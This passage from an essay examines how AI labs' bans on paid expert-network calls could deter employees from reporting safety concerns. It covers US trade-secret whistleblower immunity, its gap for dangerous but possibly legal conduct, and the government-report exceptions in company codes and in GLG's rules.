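A ban on paid calls is meant to stop employees from selling what they know. A carelessly written ban could also frighten an employee who has seen a lab hide a dangerous test result and wants to tell the authorities. A rule against discussing the company's models with any outsider would do this, even if nobody intended it to.

As AMD explained to its staff, US trade-secret law does not hold anyone liable for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosure in a sealed court filing. An employee who sues over retaliation may share the secret with her lawyer and use it in the case under seal.

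A paid call gets no such protection, because a hedge fund is not a government official and the fee makes it hard to claim that the only purpose was to report a crime. An employee worried about safety should go to a regulator or a lawyer, and a ban on consulting doesn't stop her from doing so.

The protection itself has a more serious gap, because it covers only suspected violations of law. Suppose an engineer believes that her lab skipped a safety test it had told the public it would run. That might be fraud or breach a particular statute, or it might be legal but still dangerous. She would have to make a difficult legal judgement to know whether the immunity covered her, though she could ask a lawyer in confidence whether the lab had broken the law. A lab that wants to hear about such problems could promise not to punish employees who report safety concerns to named government bodies, even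 when nobody has broken a law.

Several companies' codes include an exception for reports to the government. Meta states that its rules do not restrict employees from giving a government agency documents about a possible legal violation, even if they have not told Meta first. Google tells staff that they can always report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. AMD prohibited retaliation against people who report to the authorities, but in the same document it told staff to refer all inquiries from government officials to its lawyers. If a regulator phoned an employee about her own complaint, she might not know which instruction to follow. A lab could avoid this confusion by putting the exception in the same paragraph as the ban.

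The networks' rules need a similar exception. GLG tells experts who are uncomfortable with a client's questions to end the call and contact GLG immediately. It also forbids them to disclose any project or client to "any third party". GLG's code contains no exception for an expert's employer or the police, though its fuller terms may. An engineer who suspected her caller worked for a foreign government could conclude that she may tell only GLG.
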